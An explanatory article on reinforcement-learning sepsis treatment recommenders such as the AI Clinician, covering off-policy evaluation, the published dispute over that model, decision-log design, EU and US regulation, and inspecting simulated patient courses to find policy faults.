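# Treatment trajectories and simulation logs for checking reinforcement-learning advice in medicine

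## What does a reinforcement-learning treatment recommender do, and what can be inspected?

A reinforcement-learning treatment recommender is a computer program that suggests a treatment at each step of a patient's illness. An algorithm derives the treatment rules from the records of thousands of earlier patients, including their treatments and outcomes. It works out which choices tended to precede a good outcome in which circumstances. Researchers have built such programs for HIV, for low blood pressure and for weaning patients off ventilators, but sepsis has become the standard test case.

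Sepsis is a disordered immune response to infection that damages the body's own organs. Suppose a woman with sepsis from pneumonia arrives in intensive care with a mean arterial pressure of 58 mmHg. Doctors regard anything under 65 as dangerous. They can give her intravenous fluid, a vasopressor, or both. A vasopressor is a drug, such as noradrenaline, that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. Fluid probably helps at the very beginning, but too much carries risks (*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, 2023). Four hours later her pressure is 67, she is passing less urine, and her doctors have to set both doses again. Decades of trials have not settled how much fluid a given patient needs or when to start the vasopressor.

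Reinforcement learning describes a patient's course with a few terms, which *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) sets out for this problem. The *state* is the program's summary of the patient at one time step, including vital signs, laboratory values and earlier treatment. The *action* is the treatment the patient gets during that step. A *policy* is the rule that assigns a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, to every state. A *transition model* predicts the next state from only the current state and treatment (the Markov property), so the state must include any history that matters. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens to the patient.

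A good dose at noon may only pay off weeks later, so the algorithm does not rank treatments by their immediate reward. It ranks them by their Q-value, the total future reward it expects if the patient gets treatment *a* in state *s* now and the policy π governs every step afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_{1}+\gamma r_{2}+\gamma^{2}r_{3}+\dots \;\middle|\; s,\ a,\ \text{then } \pi\right]$$

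Here the *r*'s are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best treatment in a state is the one with the highest Q-value. The value of a policy is the reward one expects, on average, from following it throughout.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known recommender for sepsis is the AI Clinician, which a team centred on Imperial College London published in 2018. The team trained it on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston teaching hospital, and divided each patient's course into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm then sorted the steps, each with about 48 measurements, into 750 groups of similar readings. Each group is a numbered state. A woman with pneumonia might be in state 412, and the calculation then leaves out whatever distinguishes her from the other patients in that state.

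The actions form a grid of five fluid levels by five vasopressor levels, giving 25 combinations. The lowest level of each is no drug, and the other four are quartiles of the doses that doctors gave. The top fluid level covers everything above 530 mL in four hours. The only reward is +100 if the patient is alive at 90 days and −100 if not. With the discount factor γ set at 0.99, a survival reward fourteen steps ahead still counts for about 87 points, so discounting does little to favor earlier outcomes over later survival. Leaving the discount aside, a policy under which 30% of patients die has a value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100, or 40.

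The developers built the transition model by counting. For each state and treatment combination, they calculated the fraction of times that patients moved next to each of the other states. The resulting table has 750 by 750 by 25 cells, or about 14 million, but the training records contain only roughly 200,000 steps, so most cells are empty. The developers also discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then used an algorithm called policy iteration, which computes the Q-values of a starting policy, switches every state to the treatment with the highest Q-value, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. The finished policy gives more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors did.

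*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) presents the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. The model is now dated, and OVISS, a newer recommender for septic shock, uses one-hour steps and records from 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals, according to the trade publication CHEST Physician. OVISS also has a more finely graded reward, which *ABC's of AI*, a guide for clinicians, lists as −20 for a death and +1 for each reduction in noradrenaline. The guide warns that many small rewards for lowering the drug can add up and distort the policy. The AI Clinician still matters because researchers keep using it and its design. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) calls it the most prominent example of its kind and builds an experiment with clinicians on it.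 *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (November 2026) had language models choose the doses, but still used the five-by-five grid and a descendant of the AI Clinician for comparison.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Game-playing programs learn by trying moves and seeing what happens. Experimenting on septic patients in this way would be unacceptable, so treatment recommenders learn from old records, in which doctors chose treatments based on their patients' conditions. Ji and colleagues give an example in which all patients are either healthy or sick, and doctors treat the sick ones aggressively, but the sick ones still die more often. If the state leaves out how sick patients are, treatment will appear to cause deaths, and never treating will appear to be a very good policy. Statisticians call this confounding.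 It is probably present in MIMIC-III, since doctors will often have acted on information that was never recorded in the database.

There is a further difficulty. The records show how patients fared under the *clinicians' policy*, the pattern of treatment in the data, and no doctor in them was following the new policy. Estimating the value of one policy from records made under another is *off-policy evaluation*, to which *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) devotes its whole discussion, again with sepsis as the example. The AI Clinician's developers used a method called weighted importance sampling. Each past patient *i* gets a weight, which is the probability of her actual treatments under the new policy divided by their probability under the clinicians' policy, multiplied over all her steps:

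$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{clinicians}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The estimated value is then the weighted average of the patients' outcomes *R*. Patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends get large weights, and the others get weights near zero.

Suppose 100 patients each pass through two decisions, and at each one doctors start a vasopressor 20% of the time and hold off 80% of the time. The new policy starts it with probability 0.99. The AI Clinician's developers used the same 99% figure, because a policy with no randomness gives a patient zero weight the first time the doctors' choice differs from the policy's. Starting the drug multiplies a patient's weight by 0.99/0.2, or 4.95, and holding off multiplies it by 0.01/0.8, or 0.0125.

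| Treatment over two steps | Patients | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, start | 4 | 24.5 | 98% |
| One of each | 32 | 0.062 | 2% |
| Hold off, hold off | 64 | 0.00016 | 0.01% |

Four patients determine the result. If one of them had died instead of surviving, the estimated value of the policy would drop by 49 points on the AI Clinician's scale. The usual measure of this loss of usable data is the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 4.2 out of 100.

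Real courses are longer, so fewer patients match a policy all the way through. The average course in the AI Clinician's data has about fourteen steps. Even if doctors agreed with a policy four times in five, independently at each step, only 4.4% of patients would match it at all fourteen. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of clot-preventing drugs in a stroke registry, reports an effective sample size of just 93.6 from 44,894 patients. That is 0.21%, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The largest single weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

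The denominator of the weight depends on the probability that a doctor would have chosen each dose, which a second model has to estimate from the records. If that model puts the chance of starting the vasopressor at 10% when it is really 20%, the weight of each of the four decisive patients quadruples. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that deep neural networks gave badly miscalibrated probabilities on sepsis data, and that a much simpler method, which looks up the most similar past patients, gave better probabilities and therefore better evaluations.

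Current work hedges against these problems by combining methods. The language-model study of November 2026 uses a *doubly robust* estimator, which starts from a model's prediction of the outcome and uses the importance weights only to correct it. The stroke study also checks whether two different estimators agree to within 0.02. They differed by 0.055 with the ordinary reward and by 0.007 after the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding. Such agreement is useful, but two estimators that rely on the same incomplete records can agree and both be wrong.

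Other studies now test properties that a value estimate does not measure directly. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (August 2026) audits two kinds of sepsis model on MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, without retraining either. One had a sensitivity score of 0.10 and the other 0.01, and the paper attributes the higher score to that model's reliance on correlations with past treatment. MIMIC-IV comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III, so this is a fairly easy test of whether a model works on data from elsewhere.

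*Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The algorithms' scores varied significantly with the choice of metric and how the researchers set up the problem, and random policies sometimes outperformed them. In a doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, Luo (2025) recommends that researchers compare every policy with simple rules and with plain imitation of doctors, separately for different groups of patients.

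### The quarrel over the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician did very well by its own score. On a second database, from 128 American hospitals, its policy had a median estimated score of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' policy. Ignoring the discount, a gap of that size means about 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients, which is a very large effect for redistributing two old treatments.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noted that the same results included a policy of giving no fluid and no vasopressor to anyone. In most of the 500 versions of the model, the developers scored this policy higher than the doctors' treatment, a result that Jeter and colleagues said "does not pass the smell test".

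Komorowski and colleagues correctly replied that the zero-drug policy's score comes only from patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They added that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting from the same effect, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, and a policy biased towards healthy, untreated patients would recommend none.

It is a good answer to the charge that the program had drifted towards doing nothing, but it does not rule out the bias. Importance weights depend on treatments, not outcomes, so the distortion has to enter through the policy. Suppose that the sickest patients received certain doses and died, for reasons missing from the state. Those doses get low Q-values, so the policy recommends something else. Its recommendations then differ from the records in exactly the patients who died, and their deaths carry almost no weight. This can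 happen even if the policy does not recommend lower doses. The developers kept the best-scoring of 500 candidate models, so they may have been selecting for this effect.

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the method on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressor, and examined its recommendations for one of them. Between hours 20 and 35 the patient's blood pressure was below 65 mmHg for long stretches, and the program recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained in one-hour steps on a different and much smaller group, and that a single "cherry-picked trajectory" proves nothing. They are right that the example does not show a fault in the AI Clinician itself. But they also noticed that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours. They thought this very unusual, and concluded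 that some outside circumstance probably explained it and that the patient perhaps did not belong in the training data. A value estimate could not have prompted this conclusion, which depended on a clinician examining one patient's course.

Critics also objected to the four-hour step. Vasopressors act almost at once, so within a single step a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a nurse can start the drug, and the pressure can recover. The averaged record then shows normal pressure together with a vasopressor, and an algorithm could learn from this to give vasopressors to people with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that four hours was coarse and called it an initial trade-off with the available data, but the field kept using it for years. Sun and Tang (2026) still described the practical harm as unexplored in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for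 Sepsis Treatment*, a controlled comparison of steps of one, two, four and eight hours. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports a simulated trial in which models trained on fixed steps handled irregular timing poorly, and retrospective evaluation on data divided in the same way could not detect the problem.

The developers had the better case on the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted the system to be rewarded for keeping blood pressure up in the short term. The developers' reply cites trials in which improving such short-term measures either didn't help patients or harmed them, and most intensive-care doctors will have seen a patient harmed by excess fluid given to improve a reading.

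In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported simulating 2.5 million patient courses under the clinicians' policy to show that the transition model fitted the data. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, and actual mortality was 22.5%. This match is less reassuring than it sounds. A table made by counting transitions in a set of records, combined with treatment frequencies from the same records, should reproduce their averages even if it is wrong about individual patients or about treatments that doctors seldom gave.

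The other piece is *support*, the number of comparable patients who received the recommended treatment. Doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the remaining 237, nearly a third.

One of the original results was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the program's recommendations. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also point out that this analysis averaged each patient's dose differences, so a patient who got a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. They accept that their method of explanation, which ranked measurements by how well they predicted whether a patient would get a drug, gives a doctor no information about any individual recommendation. They say the program "could have learnt some incorrect decisions" and needed prospective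 testing, which came later.

Even with a high score, a second database and public code, two groups of competent people could not agree on whether the policy was sensible. Much of what they disagreed about was visible only in particular states, patients and recommendations.

### What there is to look at

The simplest thing to inspect is the *observed trajectory*: the woman's successive states, the doses she received, and whether she lived. It contains no predictions, but dividing the record into steps has already affected what it shows. Once a recommender is running in a hospital, a *decision log* can also record each recommendation with its time, the inputs and software version behind it, and what the clinician did in response.

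A *roll-out* is a prediction of the woman's course. The computer starts from her current state, draws a treatment from the policy and her next state from the transition model, and repeats this until she is discharged or dies, or the roll-out reaches a maximum length, which Ji and colleagues set at 20 steps. Because the draws are random, roll-outs from the same start differ, so a single one means little. A *simulation log* keeps the whole set, along with the model, starting state, treatments and random seed needed to reproduce it. Roll-outs from a replica of the AI Clinician included patients who left intensive care within four hours of a large vasopressor dose, which doctors would find implausible.

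People easily confuse a roll-out with a *counterfactual trajectory*, which estimates how this same woman would have fared under other treatment, given what did happen to her. Suppose she received fluid alone and recovered by morning. Her recovery is evidence that she was sturdier than the average patient in state 412. A counterfactual estimate has to use that evidence, but a new roll-out from state 412 does not. The counterfactual estimate therefore requires additional causal assumptions, which the records alone cannot confirm.

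The last things to inspect are explanations of the policy's choices. An *explanation of a single recommendation* might list the measurements that drove it, or compare the Q-value of the recommended dose with those of the alternatives. The main test of such an explanation is its *faithfulness*, the degree to which it reflects what determined the output. The AI Clinician's ranking of measurements came from a separate model that the developers had fitted to the policy's decisions, and a model like this can predict those decisions well while relying on different measurements from the policy. A *policy summary* describes the policy across all 750 states in a short set of rules or a small decision tree, and has to omit some detail to stay readable.

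How useful a display is depends heavily on who is looking at it. Before deployment, a clinician working with the developers is looking for faults in the policy. She can spend an afternoon on one strange roll-out, read the patient's notes, and send the model back for repair. The doctor at the bedside has a few minutes and one patient, and cannot repair anything. He can follow the advice, adjust it or ignore it, so information helps him only if he then follows good advice more often and bad advice less. The same display may therefore serve the two of them very differently. If a simulated course ends in a swift discharge on high-dose noradrenaline, the reviewer can tell that the transition model is broken, but a tired doctor might take the result as good news.

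## What should a decision log record, and what does the law require?

A decision log has to let a reviewer reconstruct a recommendation weeks later, when the doctor no longer remembers the shift. The ordinary hospital record is a poor substitute because it shows the doses the patient received but not what the program recommended. Staff also keep correcting and completing the record for days, so its values may differ from the ones the program had.

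### One entry in full

The entry below is invented. It concerns the woman with pneumonia, four hours after her arrival, and assumes a recommender built like the AI Clinician. A real entry would list all of the program's inputs. Lactate builds up in the blood when the circulation is failing.

| Field | Invented entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time and version | 12:00:04; policy 2.3; data-preparation code 1.7 | Which program produced the advice, and can we run it again? |
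| Inputs available at that moment | Mean arterial pressure 67 mmHg (11:55); urine 80 mL in four hours; lactate 4.1 mmol/L (sample 08:10, result 08:50); fluid so far 1,500 mL; noradrenaline 0.10 µg/kg/min | What did the program have to work with? |
| Missing or imputed values | Lactate carried forward from 08:10; newer sample from 11:40 still in the laboratory | Which inputs were old or estimated? |
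| State | 412 | Which past patients did the program group her with? |
| Options and Q-values, all with noradrenaline at its present level | Over 530 mL fluid: 61 (recommended); 180–530 mL: 60; 50–180 mL: 58 | How strongly did the program favor its advice? |
| Support, out of 310 recorded steps in state 412 | Over 530 mL: 9; 180–530 mL: 52; 50–180 mL: 74 | How often had doctors done this for similar patients? |
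| Screen | "Over 530 mL fluid, noradrenaline unchanged"; lactate 4.1 without its time; no alternatives or support | What could the doctor see? |
| Response and reason | Opened 12:07; changed 12:11: "Ultrasound 11:30: heart contracting poorly, fluid on lungs" | What did the doctor do with the advice, and why? |
| Treatment given | 100 mL fluid; noradrenaline raised to 0.14 | What did the patient receive? |
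| Added later | 12:25: lactate 2.2. 16:00: pressure 70, urine 180 mL in four hours. Day 90: alive | What happened next? |

The program's estimate for the large fluid dose was only three points higher than for the smallest dose listed. Ignoring the discount, that is a difference of about 1.5 deaths per 100 patients, and the higher estimate is based on nine of 310 recorded steps. The doctor saw only an instruction and a lactate value with no time beside it.

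Developers can easily leave out the screen field, because the program does not need it to compute anything. Without it, a reviewer who finds the low support in the log might blame a doctor for ignoring a warning that never appeared. For the response field, many designs would ask for a reason only when the doctor departs from the advice. Agreeing is then quicker, and the log contains no reasons for the cases in which a doctor accepted bad advice. The times help a little, because a doctor who accepts a large dose change two seconds after opening the screen probably did not check it.

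### Data error, model error or justified override?

The reviewer starts by comparing the inputs with the bedside charts. In the invented entry everything matches, but the lactate was nearly four hours old. The newer value of 2.2 arrived at 12:25, too late for the program to use, so the reviewer enters it and runs policy 2.3 again. If the recommendation stays the same, the old value made no difference and she can look elsewhere. If it falls to 100 mL, she has found a data fault, and the remedy is a faster laboratory feed or a warning about old values, not retraining the policy.

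She then considers the doctor's reason. A poorly contracting heart may be unable to handle another half-litre of fluid, and the patient already had fluid on her lungs. The ultrasound took place before the recommendation and bears directly on the fluid dose, and the program does not use heart function as an input. The override was therefore justified, and would have been even if the patient had died.

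The same entry also points to a weakness in the model, because state 412 groups together patients with strong hearts and patients with failing ones. One override cannot show that the policy is wrong for the other patients in state 412, so the reviewer searches the log for their entries. Suppose she finds six patients with accurate inputs and normal hearts whose doctors refused the large dose the program recommended. The policy itself is then the most likely problem, and she would start by examining the nine recorded steps on which the Q-value of 61 is based.

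The outcome at day 90 is of little use for judging this one decision, because the patient received 100 mL and lived, and nobody knows how she would have fared with 600 mL. Outcomes become informative across many entries, though they are still subject to the confounding that affects off-policy evaluation. A complete log also doesn't make the advice right, since the Q-value it records may be wrong.

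### Replaying old records

Developers can produce such entries without waiting for live patients by using *replay*, which means feeding a past patient's record to the program in the order the information arrived. The program makes its 12:00 recommendation from what was available at 12:00, then receives the data that arrived by 16:00, and so on. Replay also tests the log. If running the logged version on the logged inputs doesn't return exactly the logged recommendation, the log is incomplete. Developers can then run a new version on the same entries and read the cases where its advice differs.

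The main danger in a replay is that later information leaks in. A laboratory result has at least two times, when the sample was drawn and when the result became available. If a nurse drew blood at 11:40 and the lactate result came back at 12:25, a replay that releases the result at 11:40 gives the program a value that nobody had yet. Averages over a time step can also leak. If the mean pressure from 12:00 to 16:00 feeds the recommendation for 12:00, it already includes the patient's response to the treatment. Filling a gap by drawing a line between an earlier measurement and a later one can leak information in the same way. Diagnosis codes are another common source, because hospitals finalize them after discharge. In a review, Ramadan and colleagues found that 37 of 92 studies predicting outcomes of the same hospital stay from MIMIC data had used such codes.

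In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (November 2026) took unusual care to prevent leaks. They tested language models, which give a diagnosis, tests, treatments and a care plan in words. These models have no Q-values or fixed grid of doses, so the study's error rates do not carry over to a reinforcement-learning recommender, though most of its method does.

The researchers used 300 cases: 96 admissions to a cardiology ward in China, 96 cardiology admissions from MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from a public benchmark called ASCENT. For the Chinese records, a model split the free-text account of each stay into events. Each event had to include a word-for-word quotation from the record and the first day staff could have known about it. When the timing was uncertain, the researchers released the event on the latest plausible day, so that a mistake would withhold information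 rather than reveal it too early. They placed a checkpoint after each day's new results and before that day's treatment decisions. They also hid the doctors' own assessments and plans, because a system that could read the plan might copy it.

About a third of the events had only an inferred date, which is a weakness in a study about timing. The researchers therefore repeated part of the analysis without the 201 of 361 intermediate checkpoints that depended on inferred dates. The share of unacceptable decisions rose only slightly, from 30.3% to 32.2%.

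They then deliberately broke their own rule by giving five models the complete results of each Chinese case at every checkpoint. Another language model scored both versions. The share of cases with an acceptable final diagnosis hardly changed (77.8% with the complete record, 77.4% without), but the share with at least one unacceptable decision along the way rose from 55.3% to 88.7%. Each item of evidence had a random four-character code, so a model that cited the code of an unreleased result had certainly used it. The models did this in 52.8% of their intermediate decisions. At admission, one model ordered fewer urgent tests and more treatments than it had when later results were withheld, presumably because it already had the test results.

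Researchers usually worry about leakage because it makes a system look better than it is. That happened here on one measure, as the working diagnosis matched the final one slightly more often with the complete record. But the same decisions were much worse when judged by what anyone could have known at the time. Replaying a sepsis recommender against eventual survival is likely to mislead in a similar way.

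Even with careful timing, a replay cannot show what would have happened if the doctor had followed the program's advice. In the invented entry, the program recommended over 530 mL and the doctor gave 100. The values at 16:00 reflect the 100 mL, so the replay's next recommendation is for a patient who never received the program's treatment. Chen and colleagues met the same limit with tests, because there is no result for a test that nobody ordered. Replay can therefore check each recommendation against the recorded situation, but finding out where a whole course of the program's advice would lead requires simulation.

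### What the step-by-step review found

The study's main purpose was to find out whether a system that reaches the right diagnosis has made safe decisions along the way. Raters gave each decision two scores, based on the evidence available at its checkpoint. *Clinical validity* ran from 2 (acceptable) to 0 (unacceptable), and *potential harm* from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). A decision with a harm score of 2 or more counted as potentially unsafe. The scores are separate because an unnecessary blood test, for example, may be unjustifiable but harmless.

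The automated judge scored every decision. Clinicians then scored 1,372 decisions from a sample of 300 complete courses, with three raters for each decision and a senior physician to settle wide disagreements. The main figures are based on the clinicians' scores. Among courses at the Chinese hospital that reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one potentially unsafe decision (95% interval 42.9% to 66.9%), and 24.8% included an unacceptable one. The share with a potentially unsafe decision was 76.2% on MIMIC-IV and 39.6% on the teaching cases. The most common failure, at 42.0%, was leaving out something urgent.

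Some of these figures reflect weak models. The 76.2% came only from smaller models that the team could run itself, because data rules kept the commercial systems off MIMIC-IV. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is no longer the company's newest model, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those successes included a potentially unsafe decision. The study also did not score the treating doctors on the same scale, so it cannot show whether the systems did worse than ordinary care. Still, *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) found a similar problem. It tested 16 clinical AI agents on 750 real patient cases, and up to one in five correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case authors had prohibited. Scoring a sepsis recommender only on 90-day survival would likewise miss unsafe decisions in patients who survived.

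The researchers also tried correcting the systems. They took 150 first errors, restarted each case from the error with different feedback, and followed it for two more checkpoints.

| Feedback after the error | Error gone at next checkpoint | New, unrelated unsafe problem within two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Not accepted; reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Problem, corrected action and reason | 73.6% | 30.2% |

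A bare rejection did almost nothing. A full correction usually removed the error, but a new problem followed more often, and only 39.6% of the cases with a full correction ended with the error repaired, a defensible decision and no new unsafe problem. Raters thought that only 9% of the corrections themselves introduced a risk. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept applying corrections after newer results had made them outdated. A fixed reinforcement-learning policy cannot do this, because it doesn't take feedback as input. If a doctor overrides it at noon, it computes its 16:00 advice from the patient's new state alone. Clinical reasons in the log can improve such a policy only if developers read them and change the policy.

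The clinicians agreed very little, which is the most worrying result for anyone planning to review logs. In a pilot, ten of them rated the same 50 errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.16 on whether a decision carried moderate or severe potential harm and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. My invented reviewer reached her verdict alone, but in practice a hospital should want at least two people to review any entry that matters.

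### European law

The European Union's AI Act will require logs, but its logging duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act puts its heaviest duties, including logging, on "high-risk" systems. These include AI products that fall under medical-device law and need an outside assessment before sale. Software that recommends drug doses will normally be in this group. The duties were due to apply to these products in August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 August 2028. The regulation's earlier date, 2 December 2027, is for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and credit.

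Once the duties apply, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the manufacturer's monitoring after sale, and let the user's organization monitor the system in operation. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide for engineers notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A manufacturer could probably comply with a much less detailed log than the invented one, without Q-values, support or a copy of the screen.

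Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that manufacturers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary gives the same minimum for deployers, which here means hospitals. Six months is rather short for sepsis, because if the outcome of interest is survival at 90 days, about half the period has passed before the log entry can be completed.

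Two further duties concern the people who use the system. Manufacturers must make its operation transparent enough for deployers to understand and properly use its output, and must supply clear instructions, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* summary. The Commission's *Article 14* page covers human oversight. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it. Awareness does not guarantee that a doctor will look for such evidence before accepting the half-litre of fluid.

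The log is the natural evidence that oversight took place. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, warns that organizations tend to produce an organizational chart instead. It recommends documenting who the reviewer is, what authority she has to decide, which events trigger her intervention, how issues are escalated, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

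The August 2028 date has several qualifications. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection, and it may then limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Those articles include the manufacturer's logging duties but not Article 26, so hospitals would still have to keep their own logs. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) may bring a larger change, because it would move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties do not apply directly. The July amendment moved machinery there but not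 medical devices.

### American law

In the United States, the first question is whether a recommender counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the result as two categories, exempt software and software that the FDA regulates as a device.

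To be exempt, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must display, analyze or print medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The fourth criterion, which matters most here, is that the software's purpose must be to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them for an individual patient. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the quoted statutory wording.

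Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should present relevant information about the patient, including what is known and unknown. The screen in the invented entry would do badly on this point, because it gave an old lactate value without its time and did not mention that a newer sample was in the laboratory. Adding the Q-value of 61 would not help much, because no doctor can check at the bedside a number that an algorithm computed from 200,000 recorded steps. The doctor could weigh the nine comparable cases, but he may not have time to review anything if the patient's pressure is falling. I doubt that the maker of a sepsis recommender could rely on this exemption with much confidence.

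Under the January guidance, the FDA will no longer enforce device requirements for software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, according to the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman. That fits a case with one accepted treatment better than it fits sepsis, where the invented program put three fluid doses within three points of each other. The exemption also depends on the software's purpose and what it lets a professional do. None of the four criteria requires a log, so a company could meet them without learning whether doctors reviewed the basis of its advice.

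Separate federal rules cover the software that holds patients' records. Under a 2024 rule known as HTI-1, makers of certified record software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, including its intended use, training data and test results. These attributes describe the tool as a whole, so they would not help anyone reconstruct the advice given at 12:00. In December 2025, the federal health-IT office proposed removing the requirement in another rule, HTI-5. A hospital that wants the information would be wise to require it in the purchase contract.

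### Reading the log

Most of the work of keeping a decision log is reading the entries. If an intensive-care unit with 20 patients received a recommendation for each of them every four hours, the log would gain 120 entries a day. At two minutes each, they would take four hours a day to review. Hourly recommendations would take sixteen. Chen and colleagues' ten raters each scored about 410 decisions for the main review alone.

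A hospital could limit the work of reviewing recommendations by relaxing the checks in stages. In a hypothetical scheme, a physician approves every recommendation for the first 100 patients before anyone acts on it, reviews decisions after they are carried out for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

If the program made a harmful choice for one patient in 100, the chance of seeing no harmful choices would be 37% among the first 100 patients and less than 1% among 500. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream. In septic shock, that rate of harmful choices would be serious, and a review after the fact comes too late for the patient harmed. A hospital would want a longer first stage there, and a weekly sample that includes entries with low support, old inputs or very quick acceptance.

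The details that make a log useful also make it sensitive. An entry with exact times, laboratory values and a doctor's free-text reason can identify a patient even without her name. Chen and colleagues removed names and places and shifted 803 dates in their 100 hospital records, but still decided not to publish the case texts because an unusual illness can identify a patient. The log also identifies staff. A doctor who expects managers to count his overrides may write a safer reason than the true one, or stop overriding the advice, so hospitals should decide who can read the response field before switching the system on.

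## How do simulated patient courses expose faults in a policy?

A roll-out simulates a patient's course when a policy's advice is followed at every step, which replaying an old record cannot do. The simulated course may be badly wrong and still help a developer, because the AI Clinician's algorithm chose its treatments using the same transition model that generates the roll-outs. An absurd simulated course can therefore reveal the error behind an absurd recommendation.

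*Trajectory inspection* is a procedure for finding faults in a policy. Ji and colleagues demonstrated it on a replica of the AI Clinician, which they built from the developers' public code and 20,090 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III. They picked suspicious cases, simulated several courses for each, and compared these with the patient's real course and clinical notes. They then turned each oddity into a question they could check on the whole dataset.

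### Choosing the cases

Reading roll-outs for all 750 states would take too long, so the researchers used two rules to find the states where a fault was most likely. One rule was to look for unusually aggressive treatment. In 15 states, doctors had chosen the policy's recommended treatment at most 1% of the time. The researchers compared the recommended and usual doses in the ten most extreme of these states, and picked one where the policy recommended far more fluid and vasopressor than doctors usually gave.

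The other rule flags unusually good predicted outcomes. The researchers ran five roll-outs from each test patient's first recorded state and compared the average simulated reward with the real one. If the patient died but survives in all five roll-outs, the gap is 200 points, the largest possible.

Such a gap can arise by chance even when the model is right. Suppose the model correctly gives a patient an 80% chance of survival. All five roll-outs will end in survival about a third of the time, and one in five such patients will actually die. The rule therefore flags unlucky patients as well as badly modelled ones, and a clinician has to read the notes to tell them apart.

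### The sampling loop and its log

The simulation itself is short:

```
for each selected patient:
    for each of 5 roll-outs:
        set and record a random seed
        state = the patient's recorded state at the chosen step
        repeat up to 20 times:
            treatment  = random draw from policy(state)
            next_state = random draw from transition_model(state, treatment)
            save state, treatment and next_state in the log
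            if next_state is "alive at day 90" or "dead by day 90":
                stop this roll-out
            state = next_state
```

Five roll-outs are enough to notice something strange but too few to estimate a risk. If a patient's chance of dying in the model is 30%, the patient will survive all five roll-outs 17% of the time. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) uses 16 roll-outs for each of its 670 test patients. At the same 30% risk, a patient would survive all 16 only 0.3% of the time.

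A roll-out produces only a series of state numbers and treatments. The researchers charted blood pressure using the median reading of all past patients in each state. Every value on the chart therefore looks realistic, even if the sequence makes no medical sense.

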